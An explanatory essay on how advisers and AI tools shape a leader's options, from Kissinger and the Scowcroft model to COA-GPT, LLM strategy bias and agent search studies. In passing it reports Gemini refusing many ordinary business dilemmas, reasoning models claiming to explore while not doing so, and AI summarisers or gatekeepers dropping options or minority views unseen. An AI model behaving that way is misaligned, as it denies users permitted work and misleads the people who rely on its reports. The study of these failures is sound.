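I. M. Destler of the Brookings Institution replied to George in the same journal with *Comment* (Destler, 1972). He objected that George had carefully defined the custodian's role but paid very little attention to how anyone would get the leverage to carry it out. For example, a custodian might have to make the Pentagon share information with a weaker department, and the Pentagon could refuse. George had pointed to Cutler as someone with a well-defined, limited role, but Destler answered that Cutler seemed to have had far less influence than George's custodian would need.

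A White House official's leverage comes largely from the president's confidence, and presidents often give it to people whose judgement they value and then ask those people for advice. An official strong enough to manage the process will therefore find it hard to avoid becoming an adviser, which is a serious problem for the theory.

Destler also quoted Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, on a drawback of open debate. Sorensen observed that a president choosing between conflicting advice is also choosing between advisers, and will be slow to overrule a cabinet officer who has staked his prestige on a proposal. If so, a debate meant to give the president more options can make some of them harder to choose.

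Too much disagreement also causes problems. *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making* uses the term "polythink" for groups with so many competing views that their decision-making becomes fragmented and full of conflict.

Leaders may also dislike the system. Presidents tend to choose advisory arrangements that suit their thinking style and tolerance for conflict, and case studies suggest that they rarely change them midway. Under multiple advocacy, a president who hates arguments has to sit through them. The Center for American Progress' *Process Makes Perfect*, by contrast, finds that most modern presidents had to learn on the job and adjusted their processes over time, as Kennedy did after the Bay of Pigs. According to research that Pfiffner summarises, however, most presidents start with a fairly formal process and eventually narrow their sources to a few trusted advisers.

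George returned to the subject thirty years later with Eric Stern in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped uncover avoidable errors, but that presidents had used them so unevenly that they were hard to evaluate. Because George was assessing his own theory, the admission about uneven use is more credible than the favourable verdict.

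### Kissinger's committees

Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, had the leverage that Cutler lacked. Nixon said he wanted real options and no more lowest-common-denominator papers. Before taking office, he approved a system that put Kissinger in charge of the key committees. Through one of these, the Review Group, Kissinger approved papers going to Nixon and the NSC and controlled the council's agenda. The incoming secretaries of state and defense, William Rogers and Melvin Laird, objected to the system, but Nixon refused to change it.

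Kissinger also ordered studies from the departments, 55 in the first hundred days and about 165 in the first term. On paper, Nixon was getting more analysis of more options than his predecessors. But the number of new studies fell to eight in the first four months of 1970, partly because the most important decisions were increasingly made elsewhere. Some writers complained that the papers included "straw man" options. Kissinger later said of the studies, "It enabled me to use the bureaucracy without revealing our purposes."

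The State Department lost the most. Kissinger negotiated secretly with China, and hiding such diplomacy from Secretary of State Rogers caused years of friction. Robert McFarlane, a later national security adviser, defended the secrecy, arguing that a wider group would have leaked the talks and ended them. He may be right. The opening to China was a major achievement, although Burke notes that Kissinger's team made errors that had to be corrected later.

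Central control also brought Nixon at least one option that the departments had kept from him. Within the government, only the Army really wanted biological weapons, but the question of giving them up had never reached a president because neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would accept the political consequences of recommending it. One of the White House studies presented the option to Nixon, who renounced the weapons. In a book that George cites, Destler gives the study system much of the credit.

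Kissinger's office both blocked options and rescued them, and Rogers had no dependable way to correct it. When Kissinger left him out, he could complain to Nixon, but Nixon had approved the arrangement and often wanted the secrecy himself.

### Iran-Contra and the Scowcroft model

Under Ronald Reagan, the NSC staff went further and ran a secret operation. McFarlane devised a scheme to sell arms to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. His successor, John Poindexter, expanded the scheme to divert some of the proceeds to the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. This led to the Iran-Contra scandal.

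Reagan appointed a commission under former senator John Tower to find out what had gone wrong. It found that the staff had ignored established procedures and taken direct control of the operation. The council's members reviewed the plan too rarely, nobody below cabinet level vetted it adequately, and the staff underused intelligence and did not properly address the legal limits. These failings overlap heavily with George's list, particularly the danger of letting a plan's supporters check its assumptions.

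Secretary of State George Shultz later testified that Reagan "was not being given accurate information", according to a transcript on Brown University's website. Shultz believed that the people informing the president had a conflict of interest because they wanted him to give speeches that would bail them out. Fifteen years earlier, Alexander George had warned against combining the jobs of custodian and implementer.

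The commission wanted future national security advisers to make sure the council considered a full range of options, with the risks of each, and to leave operations to the departments. Scowcroft, one of its three members, put its advice into practice when he returned to the post under George H.W. Bush in 1989.

His version, now known as the Scowcroft model, set up the NSC's familiar hierarchy of working groups, deputies and principals. Some of the most important safeguards were Scowcroft's personal habits. When Bush announced a decision at their morning meeting, Scowcroft phoned the other principals to ask whether they saw a problem. He also had his deputy, Robert Gates, sit in so that two people heard what the president said.

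Mulder and Piliero (2023) write in *Honest Brokers in the Gray Zone* that Scowcroft's model struck an ideal balance between a weak NSC and an overbearing one. Adams-Smith calls it the gold standard and credits it with the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Both judgements are common in Washington, but Mulder and Piliero may be partial because they began their study at the Atlantic Council, which has a centre named after Scowcroft.

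Bush may deserve much of the credit. He had run the CIA and served eight years as vice president, and he knew most of his advisers well. Good Authority's *Sure, Trump's advisers aren't the first to push back against a president* cites research on how a president with substantive experience can spot missing information or badly thought-out options, as Bush did during the Gulf War. A less experienced president with the same committees might have missed those problems.

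### When every agency has a veto

Scowcroft liked the principals' committee partly because its members often agreed, which saved the president's time. The deputies were also responsible for agreeing on a narrower set of options. This is efficient, but it can lead to a very different failure from Kissinger's.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *The National Security Council's Decision-Making Process*, Jim Thompson, who worked on the NSC staff under Presidents Obama and Biden, describes how each layer of committees tends to remove options. Agencies protect their own interests and avoid conflict with one another, so proposals that threaten the Pentagon's budget or upset the State Department's diplomacy quietly disappear. The president often sees only a recommendation that everybody can accept, or minor variations on current policy.

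Whether an option reaches the president depends more on the rule for passing options up than on the number of agencies involved. Suppose five agencies judge an option independently, each with an 80% chance of supporting it. If all five must agree, the option reaches the president about 33% of the time. If any one of them can send it up, as the Planning Board's rules on splits roughly allowed, it gets through more than 99.9% of the time. Real agencies influence each other, so the true gap would be smaller. But under a consensus rule any agency can block an option, so adding another agency makes the option less likely to get through.

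Thompson wants the process to give the president several distinct options even if some agencies object. He also suggests creating a separate route for analysis that doesn't need consensus, and letting the NSC staff write its own options, which would bring back some of Kissinger's power. The biological weapons decision shows that options do get lost, but we can't tell how often from Thompson's essay, which draws on an insider's experience and includes no count of lost options and no named case.

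### Trump's two presidencies

Before his first term, Donald Trump told technology executives that he had "no formal chain of command". Pfiffner (2018), in *Organizing the Trump Presidency*, writes that as many as ten members of his early White House staff could walk into the Oval Office. The president had no dependable process for comparing what came through these many channels.

Trump's advisers could still keep options from him. The Los Angeles Times' *McMaster caught in the middle as Mattis and Tillerson maneuver to constrain Trump* (2018) reported that Trump was angry with his national security adviser, H.R. McMaster, for not presenting the options he wanted, or not quickly enough. Options under discussion at the time included limited airstrikes on North Korea. A president can complain about a missing option, as Trump did, only if he has already thought of it.

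In his second term, Trump has relied much less on the NSC. Marco Rubio is both secretary of state and national security adviser, the first person to hold both posts at once since Kissinger in the 1970s. Adams-Smith, writing in *The Foreign Service Journal* in 2026, describes cuts that have left a "skeletal" staff, fewer meetings between agencies and very few meetings of the council itself. A small group that includes Rubio, relatives, envoys and business advisers now dominates.

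She blames this for several failures in early 2026, including the handling of the war with Iran. Officials gave conflicting answers about the war's aims, and thousands of Americans scrambled to leave the Middle East. Preparing for and holding a serious NSC meeting could have made leaders settle on clear political aims and weigh the risks to citizens in the region. Administration officials reply that they have little need for such coordination when the cabinet members responsible for security get along and share the president's goals.

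The officials' defence is weak, because advisers who get along can easily agree too quickly, which is the first malfunction on George's list. But Adams-Smith doesn't show that a particular option on Iran failed to reach Trump. She suspects that NSC meetings are exercises in groupthink, partly because of televised cabinet meetings, where few people would contradict a president in any administration. The records that would settle the matter may not become public for many years.

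Rubio's double role is probably a bigger problem than the size of the staff. Mulder and Piliero put Scowcroft's staff at 40 to 45 people, compared with more than 400 under Obama. Rubio manages the debate while also representing one of the departments in it. Richard Haass, who worked for Scowcroft, saw the same flaw in the working groups that assistant secretaries of state chaired, since the chair had to be both player and referee.

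### What carries over to software

Many of these failures don't depend on anyone's ambition. A president who relies on one source is in trouble whether that source is an embassy or an AI summary. An AI staff system that drafts options, ranks them and summarises the objections would combine the jobs of adviser and custodian. It would have no reputation to protect, so George's worry about conflicting loyalties applies less. But if it overlooked a flaw while drafting a plan, it could easily overlook that flaw again when checking the plan.

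A president can reject software's advice without humiliating a cabinet officer, which removes much of the problem that Destler described. Software also has no budget to defend, so it might present an option that every department would rather withhold, as the White House study did with biological weapons. That advantage would disappear if the departments controlled the software's inputs or decided which of its drafts reached the president.

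Human and AI gatekeepers differ most in how they get caught. A human gatekeeper has a career to lose and rivals who would like the job. When a person blocks an option, someone who wanted it can usually complain. Rogers knew that Kissinger was shutting him out and resented it. Shultz testified before Congress. Other officials leaked, kept notes or wrote memoirs, which is how we know about most of these cases.

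When an AI system drafts an option and then discards it, there may be no official who argued for it or who loses standing when it is dropped. The software may keep a complete log, which would be a better record than any memoir, but someone would need a reason to read it.

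## Generating options: what a model proposes and what it leaves out

A log can record the options an AI system drafted and then dropped, but not the ones it never drafted. Which options it drafts depends on how the model writes, what it was trained on and what the staff asked for. Language models lean towards certain answers, and people who use them tend to end up with similar ideas. But people working alone usually think of few options, so AI can still give a leader more to choose from.

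### From a brief to a list of options

A language model writes by continuing a text. It gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability based on everything before it. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

COA-GPT, the planning tool the US Army is testing, uses this process to write courses of action. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe an early version that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. It worked in five steps:

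1. A standing prompt gave the model its role as a commander's assistant, some short excerpts from military doctrine and a template for each plan.
2. The staff added the mission, the terrain and the position of every known unit on both sides.
3. The model wrote a plan with a name, a short explanation and a command for each friendly unit.
4. The commander asked for changes in ordinary language, and the model rewrote the plan.
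5. Once the commander approved it, the software ran the plan in a simulation and reported a score.

The prompt alone can rule out many options. In the experiments, the force had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy the enemy and take an objective on the far side. The model could give a unit only two commands: advance to a point while fighting anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. It had no command for avoiding a fight. The template required each plan to "differ significantly from the others", but the experimenters' prompt asked for only one plan.

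Training also limits what the model proposes, before the staff type anything. The model learned from text in which some ideas are far more common than others, and its vendor then trained it to favour particular values and ways of answering.

Running the same prompt again helps less than one might expect. If an option has probability $q$ of appearing in any one answer, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ answers is

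$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If an option has a 1% chance of appearing in any one answer, it has a 3% chance of appearing at least once in three answers and about a 40% chance in fifty. At 0.1% per answer, it has only a 5% chance in fifty. Asking for several options in one answer works differently, because the model can avoid repeating what it has already written.

Large pools of AI ideas tend to be repetitive. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI-generated ideas were less varied than human ones in all five datasets it compared, though some of the models were as old as GPT-3.

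### What COA-GPT counts as a good plan

COA-GPT's simulation ran in a modified version of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and 10 for each that retreated over a bridge. The published rules list no separate points for taking the objective. The penalty for retreating also fits badly with the doctrine in the prompt, which lists organised withdrawal as a basic defensive task.

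Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. Even without human feedback, the text-only version beat earlier AI systems on average, including one trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert. COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other methods did, perhaps because it gave each unit one order at the start, while the human could steer units throughout.

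Human feedback raised the average score and reduced the spread. Since the game involves little chance, Goecks and Waytowich attribute the spread to differences between the plans. If they are right, the feedback probably made the plans more alike as well as better.

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) compares this scoring to the body counts that American commanders reported in Vietnam. A plan that kills the most enemies can score best even when going around them would be wiser. The score also leaves out civilian harm, morale and long-term consequences. These experiments used the score only to rate finished plans, not to train the model, so it could not have kept the model from writing a less lethal plan. It would remove options if a staff used it to decide which plans the commander sees.

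### "Trendslop"

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, tested which strategies models prefer. Their *Harvard Business Review* article uses "trendslop" for the tendency to recommend fashionable ideas over ones that suit the situation. They gave seven models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, a choice between two strategies in each of seven areas:

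- exploring new markets or exploiting existing business
- centralising or decentralising authority
- short-term or long-term performance
- competing or collaborating
- radical or incremental innovation
- differentiation (a distinctive product at a higher price) or commoditisation (a standard product at low cost)
- automating work or using technology to augment workers

Each model answered 50 times. In most areas, nearly all of them leaned the same way, and they strongly preferred differentiation, augmentation and the long term. The models varied substantially only when choosing between exploring and exploiting.

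The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials on GPT-5 to see whether better prompts would help. They reversed the order of the options, told the model it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, and promised a reward for success. In the choices about differentiation and augmentation, no prompt change reduced the share of biased answers by 2% or more. In the other five areas, prompt changes shifted the answers by 22% on average, sometimes towards the bias and sometimes away from it. Most of that shift came from the order of the options, which does not indicate better reasoning.

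Adding context about the company had little more effect. In another set of over 15,000 trials, the researchers described companies ranging from a technology start-up to a traditional construction firm. The descriptions changed the share of biased answers by an average of 11%, again raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. A manager could describe a discount retailer in detail and still get advice to make its products more distinctive, although Walmart and Costco succeeded by keeping costs low.

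Romasanta and colleagues blame the training data, since business writing online contains a lot of praise for innovation and collaboration and much less about efficient supply chains. This is plausible, but their trials measured only the answers, and training by the vendors could produce similar preferences. They also don't report how human managers answered the same questions. Wording may matter too, because "commoditisation" sounds like a misfortune. Some models might have answered differently if the choice had been "cost leadership", the usual name for the strategy.

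### The behavioural feasible set

In *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements tries to measure how far an organisation can move a model away from its vendor's preferences. Park defines the *behavioural feasible set* as the range of recommendations a system can realistically produce after the vendor has trained it.

Take a situation $x$ in which the model answers the same neutral question many times. Its answers form a baseline distribution $p_0$, such as 90% for one option and 10% for the other. Changing the prompt produces a different distribution, $p$. The feasible set contains every distribution close enough to the baseline:

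$$\mathcal{F}(x)=\{\,p : D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)\le \kappa(x)\,\}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\kappa$ limits how far the model's behaviour can move. In Park's account, an organisation can use prompts, documents and workflows to shift the model's behaviour within the set, but it can't enlarge the set without access to the model's weights.

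Now suppose there are two options, and the model picks option B with probability $p_0$ in neutral conditions. For it to start favouring option A, the probability of B has to fall below one half. This is possible only if

$$\kappa \ge d(\tfrac12\,\|\,p_0)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{p_0}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{1-p_0}$$

The threshold is 0.51 nats for a $p_0$ of 0.90, 1.61 for 0.99 and 2.76 for 0.999. A nat is a unit of information, like a bit but based on natural logarithms.

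A model that normally picks B 90% of the time is less likely than a fair coin to produce a long run of answers split evenly between A and B, by a factor of about 1.7 for each answer. The factor is 5 at 99% and nearly 16 at 99.9%. A user could hardly notice the difference between 99% and 99.9%, but the model at 99.9% is much harder to shift toward A.

Nobody outside the vendor can observe $\kappa$ directly, so Park looked at whether models changed their recommendations under pressure. The first study used 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising. Option A is to continue production and keep monitoring, and option B is to stop and find the source. Option B was the more cautious or ethical choice in each dilemma, and Park expected the vendors' training to favour it.

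Each model answered every dilemma 50 times in neutral conditions, then 50 times under each of three pressures to choose A: a reminder of the duty to shareholders, a threat of bankruptcy, and competition. Park counted a reversal when a model switched from favouring B to favouring A.

| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured B at first | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before the vendor's further training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
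| Llama 3.1 8B, after that training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

How often a model reversed depended on the subject as well as the vendor. Neither GPT nor Claude ever reversed on physical safety or honesty. On the welfare of third parties, GPT reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. Park had also planned to test Google's Gemini but left it out of the main analysis because it refused to answer many of the dilemmas.

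The threshold also predicted fairly well which answers would change. Among the dilemmas where the trained Llama favoured B, its answer reversed under at least one pressure in two of the four with the lowest thresholds and in none of the nine with the highest. These numbers are small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

The comparison between the two versions of Llama is imperfect, partly because the untrained version may have been close to guessing. It picked B 49% of the time overall, and only 58% of the time in the dilemmas where it favoured B. A fair coin would "reverse" about 44% of the time by Park's definition, so much of the 67% could be noise. The vendor's further training also teaches a model to follow instructions and answer consistently, and those skills alone could make its choices steadier.

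Park's experiment doesn't support the conclusion that organisations have a problem "better prompting cannot resolve", because Park deliberately kept the prompts simple and all four models were small. A larger model, or a longer prompt that explained the company's legal position, might have given different results. It's also unclear whether more reversals would be better. A food company may well want an adviser that still recommends finding the contamination when money is short.

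In the second study, both versions of Llama ranked the claims of shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions. Training reduced the share of answers that ranked shareholders first from 69% to 28% and raised the share that ranked customers first from 8% to 42%. A company that adopts such a model could therefore take on the vendor's priorities without knowing it.

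The trained model was hardly more balanced than the untrained one. Park converts the rankings into weights and adds up how far each weight is from an equal share. This total was 0.316 before training and 0.300 afterwards. Park takes this to mean that balance is far away, but by the paper's own formula, it may be closer. Reaching perfect balance requires a budget of at least $\tfrac12 I_0^2$, where $I_0$ is the total imbalance. For the trained model that is 0.045 nats, less than a tenth of what it takes to reverse a 90% preference. This is only a minimum, so it doesn't prove that balance is easy to reach.

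### Forced choices and open questions

Both sets of experiments mostly had models choose between two options, but a staff developing courses of action needs a list. Suppose a model always ranks a cautious plan first and a risky one second. It will pick the cautious plan in every forced choice, making Park's threshold infinite, but it will still list both plans whenever it is asked for two options. A strong preference in a forced choice is therefore good evidence of what a system will recommend, but much weaker evidence of what it will leave out.

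The preference matters more when a tool produces only one plan, as COA-GPT did in its experiments, because the model's second choice never appears. Even here, a few dozen answers can't show that a model would never choose an option. In 59 of its 60 tests under pressure, Claude never picked A in 50 attempts, but its true chance of picking A could still be several per cent.

When Romasanta and colleagues let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended combining two strategies, such as offering a distinctive product and having the lowest costs. They call this the "hybrid trap" because a company that tries to do both may do neither well. A single blended plan is worse for a leader than two separate options because it hides the trade-off between them. Denzel and the other planners in Japan had the same problem with their AI-drafted frameworks.

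Forced choices can also make a model look more thorough than it is, because the experimenter supplies both options and the test can't show whether the model would have missed a third. At the food factory, for instance, the company could also keep one production line running while it inspected the others.

Romasanta and colleagues advise managers to expand their options with models but make the choice themselves. They say models excel at generating alternatives, but their trials didn't test this. A direct test would give staffs and AI systems the same open-ended brief, have experts compile as complete a list of workable options as possible, and count how many of those options each group found.

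### How few options people think of

In the 1980s, Charles Gettys and colleagues ran similar tests on people, asking them to list possible actions for realistic problems, such as a university's shortage of parking. The participants missed many good actions and thought their lists were more complete than they were. Paul Nutt, who studied hundreds of real decisions in organisations, found that managers often seized on an early idea and did little to look for others.

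Military staffs have procedures that push them to do better, but Gallitelli writes that a commander and staff typically have the time and people to evaluate only two or three courses of action. That human baseline is quite low, and a tool like COA-GPT could draft dozens. An AI system that omits half the good options may still find more of them than a tired staff would, especially if the staff add their own.

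### Thousands of options in the Air Force trials

The US Air Force compared people and machines in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments in Las Vegas in 2025. In the second experiment, software developers had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that AI tools generated 30 times more options than human teams, with similar accuracy. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Major General Robert Claude was less positive in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and AI produced ten in about eight seconds, but some of the AI plans wouldn't have worked. The errors were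 subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

Even so, AI may have produced more workable options than the humans did. The Department of War mentions a tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time before a possible fix. At that rate, seven of the ten AI plans would have been usable, compared with at most three human plans. Someone would still have had to identify the three unusable AI plans.

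The third experiment, in September 2025, covered harder problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's results. People took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable. The best AI tool was up to 90% faster, and 97% of its options were viable.

That comparison favours the machines, because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiment, listed other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted all of it so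 its software could use it. None of the industry tools was ready for real operations.

None of these accounts describes how much the options differed. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is an average of 300 each. A tool could reach that number for a single target by combining five aircraft, four weapons, three routes and five departure times. Every plan would involve striking the target, so the list would omit the option of leaving it alone. The extra plans could still help if an aircraft broke down.

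The Air Force has continued the series. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, describes a two-week event in which a member of the Space Force led the operational crew, and reports findings on workload and teamwork between the services. More detailed results may exist in secret. South Korean researchers Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, note that security rules limit what anyone publishes about systems that automate the whole planning process.

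### More ideas each, less variety between them

Research on creativity has looked more closely at variety. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 experiments that compared people working with AI and people working alone. The AI users' ideas, designs and texts were more alike. The effect was small but statistically significant, and publication bias didn't explain it.

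A conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of $d = 0.334$, or a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. An earlier analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a much larger loss of diversity, with an effect of 0.86, but it used only six measurements.

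In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Dolan (2026) explains that AI made people's ideas more alike, and that this effect was strongest when they had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. It was weaker in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A military or policy brief is much more like the transport problem. Dolan also reports tentative evidence that people's ideas stayed more alike after they stopped using AI.

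These studies measure variety across people, so an individual user may still benefit. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* describes an experiment in which people wrote very short stories, some of them starting from AI-generated ideas. The AI ideas made individual stories more novel, particularly those by less creative writers, but also made the stories more similar to each other.

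The same thing could happen in a headquarters. Suppose six officers each think of two options on their own and four of the twelve are duplicates, which leaves the commander with eight. With AI, each officer brings five options, but if they all come from the same pool of seven, the commander sees at most seven. The commander would have slightly fewer options even though every officer felt better prepared. If only one officer were working on the problem, AI would be a clear improvement, because it would raise the number of options from two to five.

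The ideas a model produces depend heavily on how people use it. In a cartoon-caption contest that the magazine also describes, variety fell when AI generated the ideas but not when people wrote the captions and AI only helped select them. In a study of ways to reuse waste, after each answer people told the model to tackle a different problem with a different solution. The resulting ideas were about as novel as those from a human crowd and better in overall quality.

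Other researchers have restored variety by changing what the AI supplies. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) had ten different AI characters write story plots. People who worked from these plots wrote stories as varied as those of people who worked without AI. Warwick Business School's *AI bubbles* reports that people using a web search tool that deliberately showed unusual results came up with twice as many distinct groups of ideas as people using a standard search.

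This is evidence that language models need not narrow the options. Trendslop was hard to reduce when researchers asked a model to pick between two strategies, but simple instructions to be different worked much better when people asked for new ideas. However, many of these studies measure variety by how similar the texts are in meaning, and plans can describe the same attack in quite different terms, so a staff that asks for five different plans still has to check whether the units would do different things in each.

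## Filtering and presenting: how a short list steers the choice

A staff that has twenty draft plans, whether officers or software wrote them, has to discard most of them before the leader sees any. Someone then orders and describes the remaining plans, and may mark one as recommended. Researchers use the term *choice architecture* for how people select, order, describe and preset options, which affects what others choose. Leaders can see the order and wording of the options they receive, but it is much harder for them to notice that an option is missing.

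### The car that wouldn't start

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published in 1978. It used a fault tree, a diagram that branches into the possible causes of a failure, in this case a car that wouldn't start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged under each.

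Two other groups of students saw trees with three of the six branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the tree probably didn't cover all possibilities. If these two groups had allowed for the missing branches, their estimate for "other" would have equaled the first group's estimates for "other" and the removed branches combined.

| Who saw which tree | "Other" should have been | "Other" was | Share of the missing causes restored |
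|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other", and mechanics put 6.0% there. The last column shows how much of the required increase happened. Most of the probability from the pruned branches went to the branches people could still see. Among students who saw the first pruned tree, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

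Slovic and his co-authors concluded that the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, were almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. The mechanics did noticeably better by the measure in the last column, although there were only 29 of them. But they still restored less than half of what was missing, even in their own trade.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail for any reason. So a briefing that leaves out some of the ways a plan could go wrong may make the plan look safer and draw attention to the wrong dangers.

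The wording of the task may explain part of the effect. The instructions called the branches "major deficiencies", which gave people some reason to think that the chart included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, which they called credibility. They also tested whether the missing causes don't come to mind, and whether people are unsure which causes belong under which branch. A leader would underestimate the gaps in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Asking "what else could it be?" may help someone who has forgotten about the ignition. It does less for someone who trusts the staff to have covered it, and a leader could easily come to trust an AI system that has been right for months.

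### What AI summaries omit

AI summaries tend to under-represent minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found this pattern when it tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions that Americans had written about ten public questions. The order in which the models received the opinions also affected the results.

The researchers scored the summaries with a small model trained on people's ratings. Its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human judgements, so they are a rough guide to any single summary. The best general-purpose language model did much worse as a judge, at about 0.20, so staff who ask a chatbot whether its own summary is fair may get an unreliable answer. The study tested models but not civil servants, and people who summarise hundreds of comments also drop minority views.

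A staff usually summarises far fewer papers than that, perhaps six memos on one decision. A model might handle six memos better than 300 opinions. But leaving out a minority view could do more damage with so few memos, because the one that disagrees may contain the only alternative.

AI-written objections can also reflect some groups' views more than others'. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, November 2026) compared AI feedback on proposed US regulations with public comments. Federal agencies must publish most draft rules and invite comments. The study collected 42.3 million of these comments, on rules from 44 agencies, and asked language models how each proposal should change. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched real comments. For most models, the feedback overlapped most with the claims of government commenters, matching as much as 68% of them, and least with those of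 labour unions, matching as little as 26%. Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of commenter didn't remove the skew.

This tested how models write feedback, not how they summarise it, and a point that no human raised may still be a good one. But the models' criticisms were general, with fewer citations and less first-hand experience than the human ones. Specific objections from outsiders evidently change rules, since agencies took wording directly from comments in 11% of the cases where a comment concerned a provision they later modified, and in 26% where it concerned one they added. A leader who asks an AI staff system for "the main objections" and gets a list of generic ones could think that the plan had survived serious criticism.

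### Agents that stop looking early

An AI agent that searches for options can also narrow the list by examining only a few of them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which AI agents shopped on behalf of customers. Each agent searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them and accepted an offer. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found, however many the search returned.

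Longer lists also led to worse choices. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business it was given, but this didn't improve its results. In 60% to 100% of cases, the agents chose the first proposal they received, and they almost never chose the third. Accepting the first adequate offer is reasonable when the offers are equally good, but in a headquarters it would favour whichever office sent its draft first.

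Those models were from 2025, and current ones are far more capable, but two experiments from 2026 found similar behaviour. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), AI agents had 50 chances to delegate a task to one of two other agents, one of which was better. A sensible strategy is to try both, then mostly use the better one. Instead, the agents settled on one within the first few rounds and rarely switched, and in many runs that was the worse one.

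Reasoning models may not be exploring even when their output describes exploration. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found no correlation, among reasoning models, between the strength of a model's stated intention to explore and how novel or rare its proposals were. Giving a model a tool that estimated its uncertainty made the correlations positive. A statement in an AI staff system's log that it will "consider a wide range of alternatives" is therefore weak evidence that it did.

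If agents do worse with long lists, how many options should a leader see? *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) treats this as a trade-off between the user's effort in explaining what they want and their effort in reading a longer list. When the assistant knows little about the user's preferences, a single recommendation is risky, while several let the user correct its guess. In the paper's model, an assistant that can tune its recommendations optimally should rely on either a precise request or a long list, whichever takes the user less effort. An assistant that simply samples from its beliefs about the user may need some of both.

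A commander's guidance to the staff works like the user's request in Dong and colleagues' model, and vague guidance is a good reason to ask for more options. But Dong and colleagues assume that the assistant's objective matches the user's. If the objectives differ, the number of options matters for another reason.

### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes what happens when one party controls the proposals and another can only accept or refuse. In its example, an official who wants the largest possible school budget proposes one to local voters. If the voters refuse, they get a fallback budget set by law. Many will accept a budget well above the one they want, as long as the fallback is even worse.

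The same reasoning applies to a single leader. Suppose the possible policies run from 0 to 100, say in thousands of troops. The leader's ideal is 50, and she dislikes an outcome more the further it is from 50 in either direction. If she does nothing, the current policy of 20 continues. That is 30 away from her ideal, so she will accept anything from 20 to 80. A gatekeeper who wants 80 can offer only 80 and get it. (At exactly 80 she doesn't care either way, and the model assumes she says yes.)

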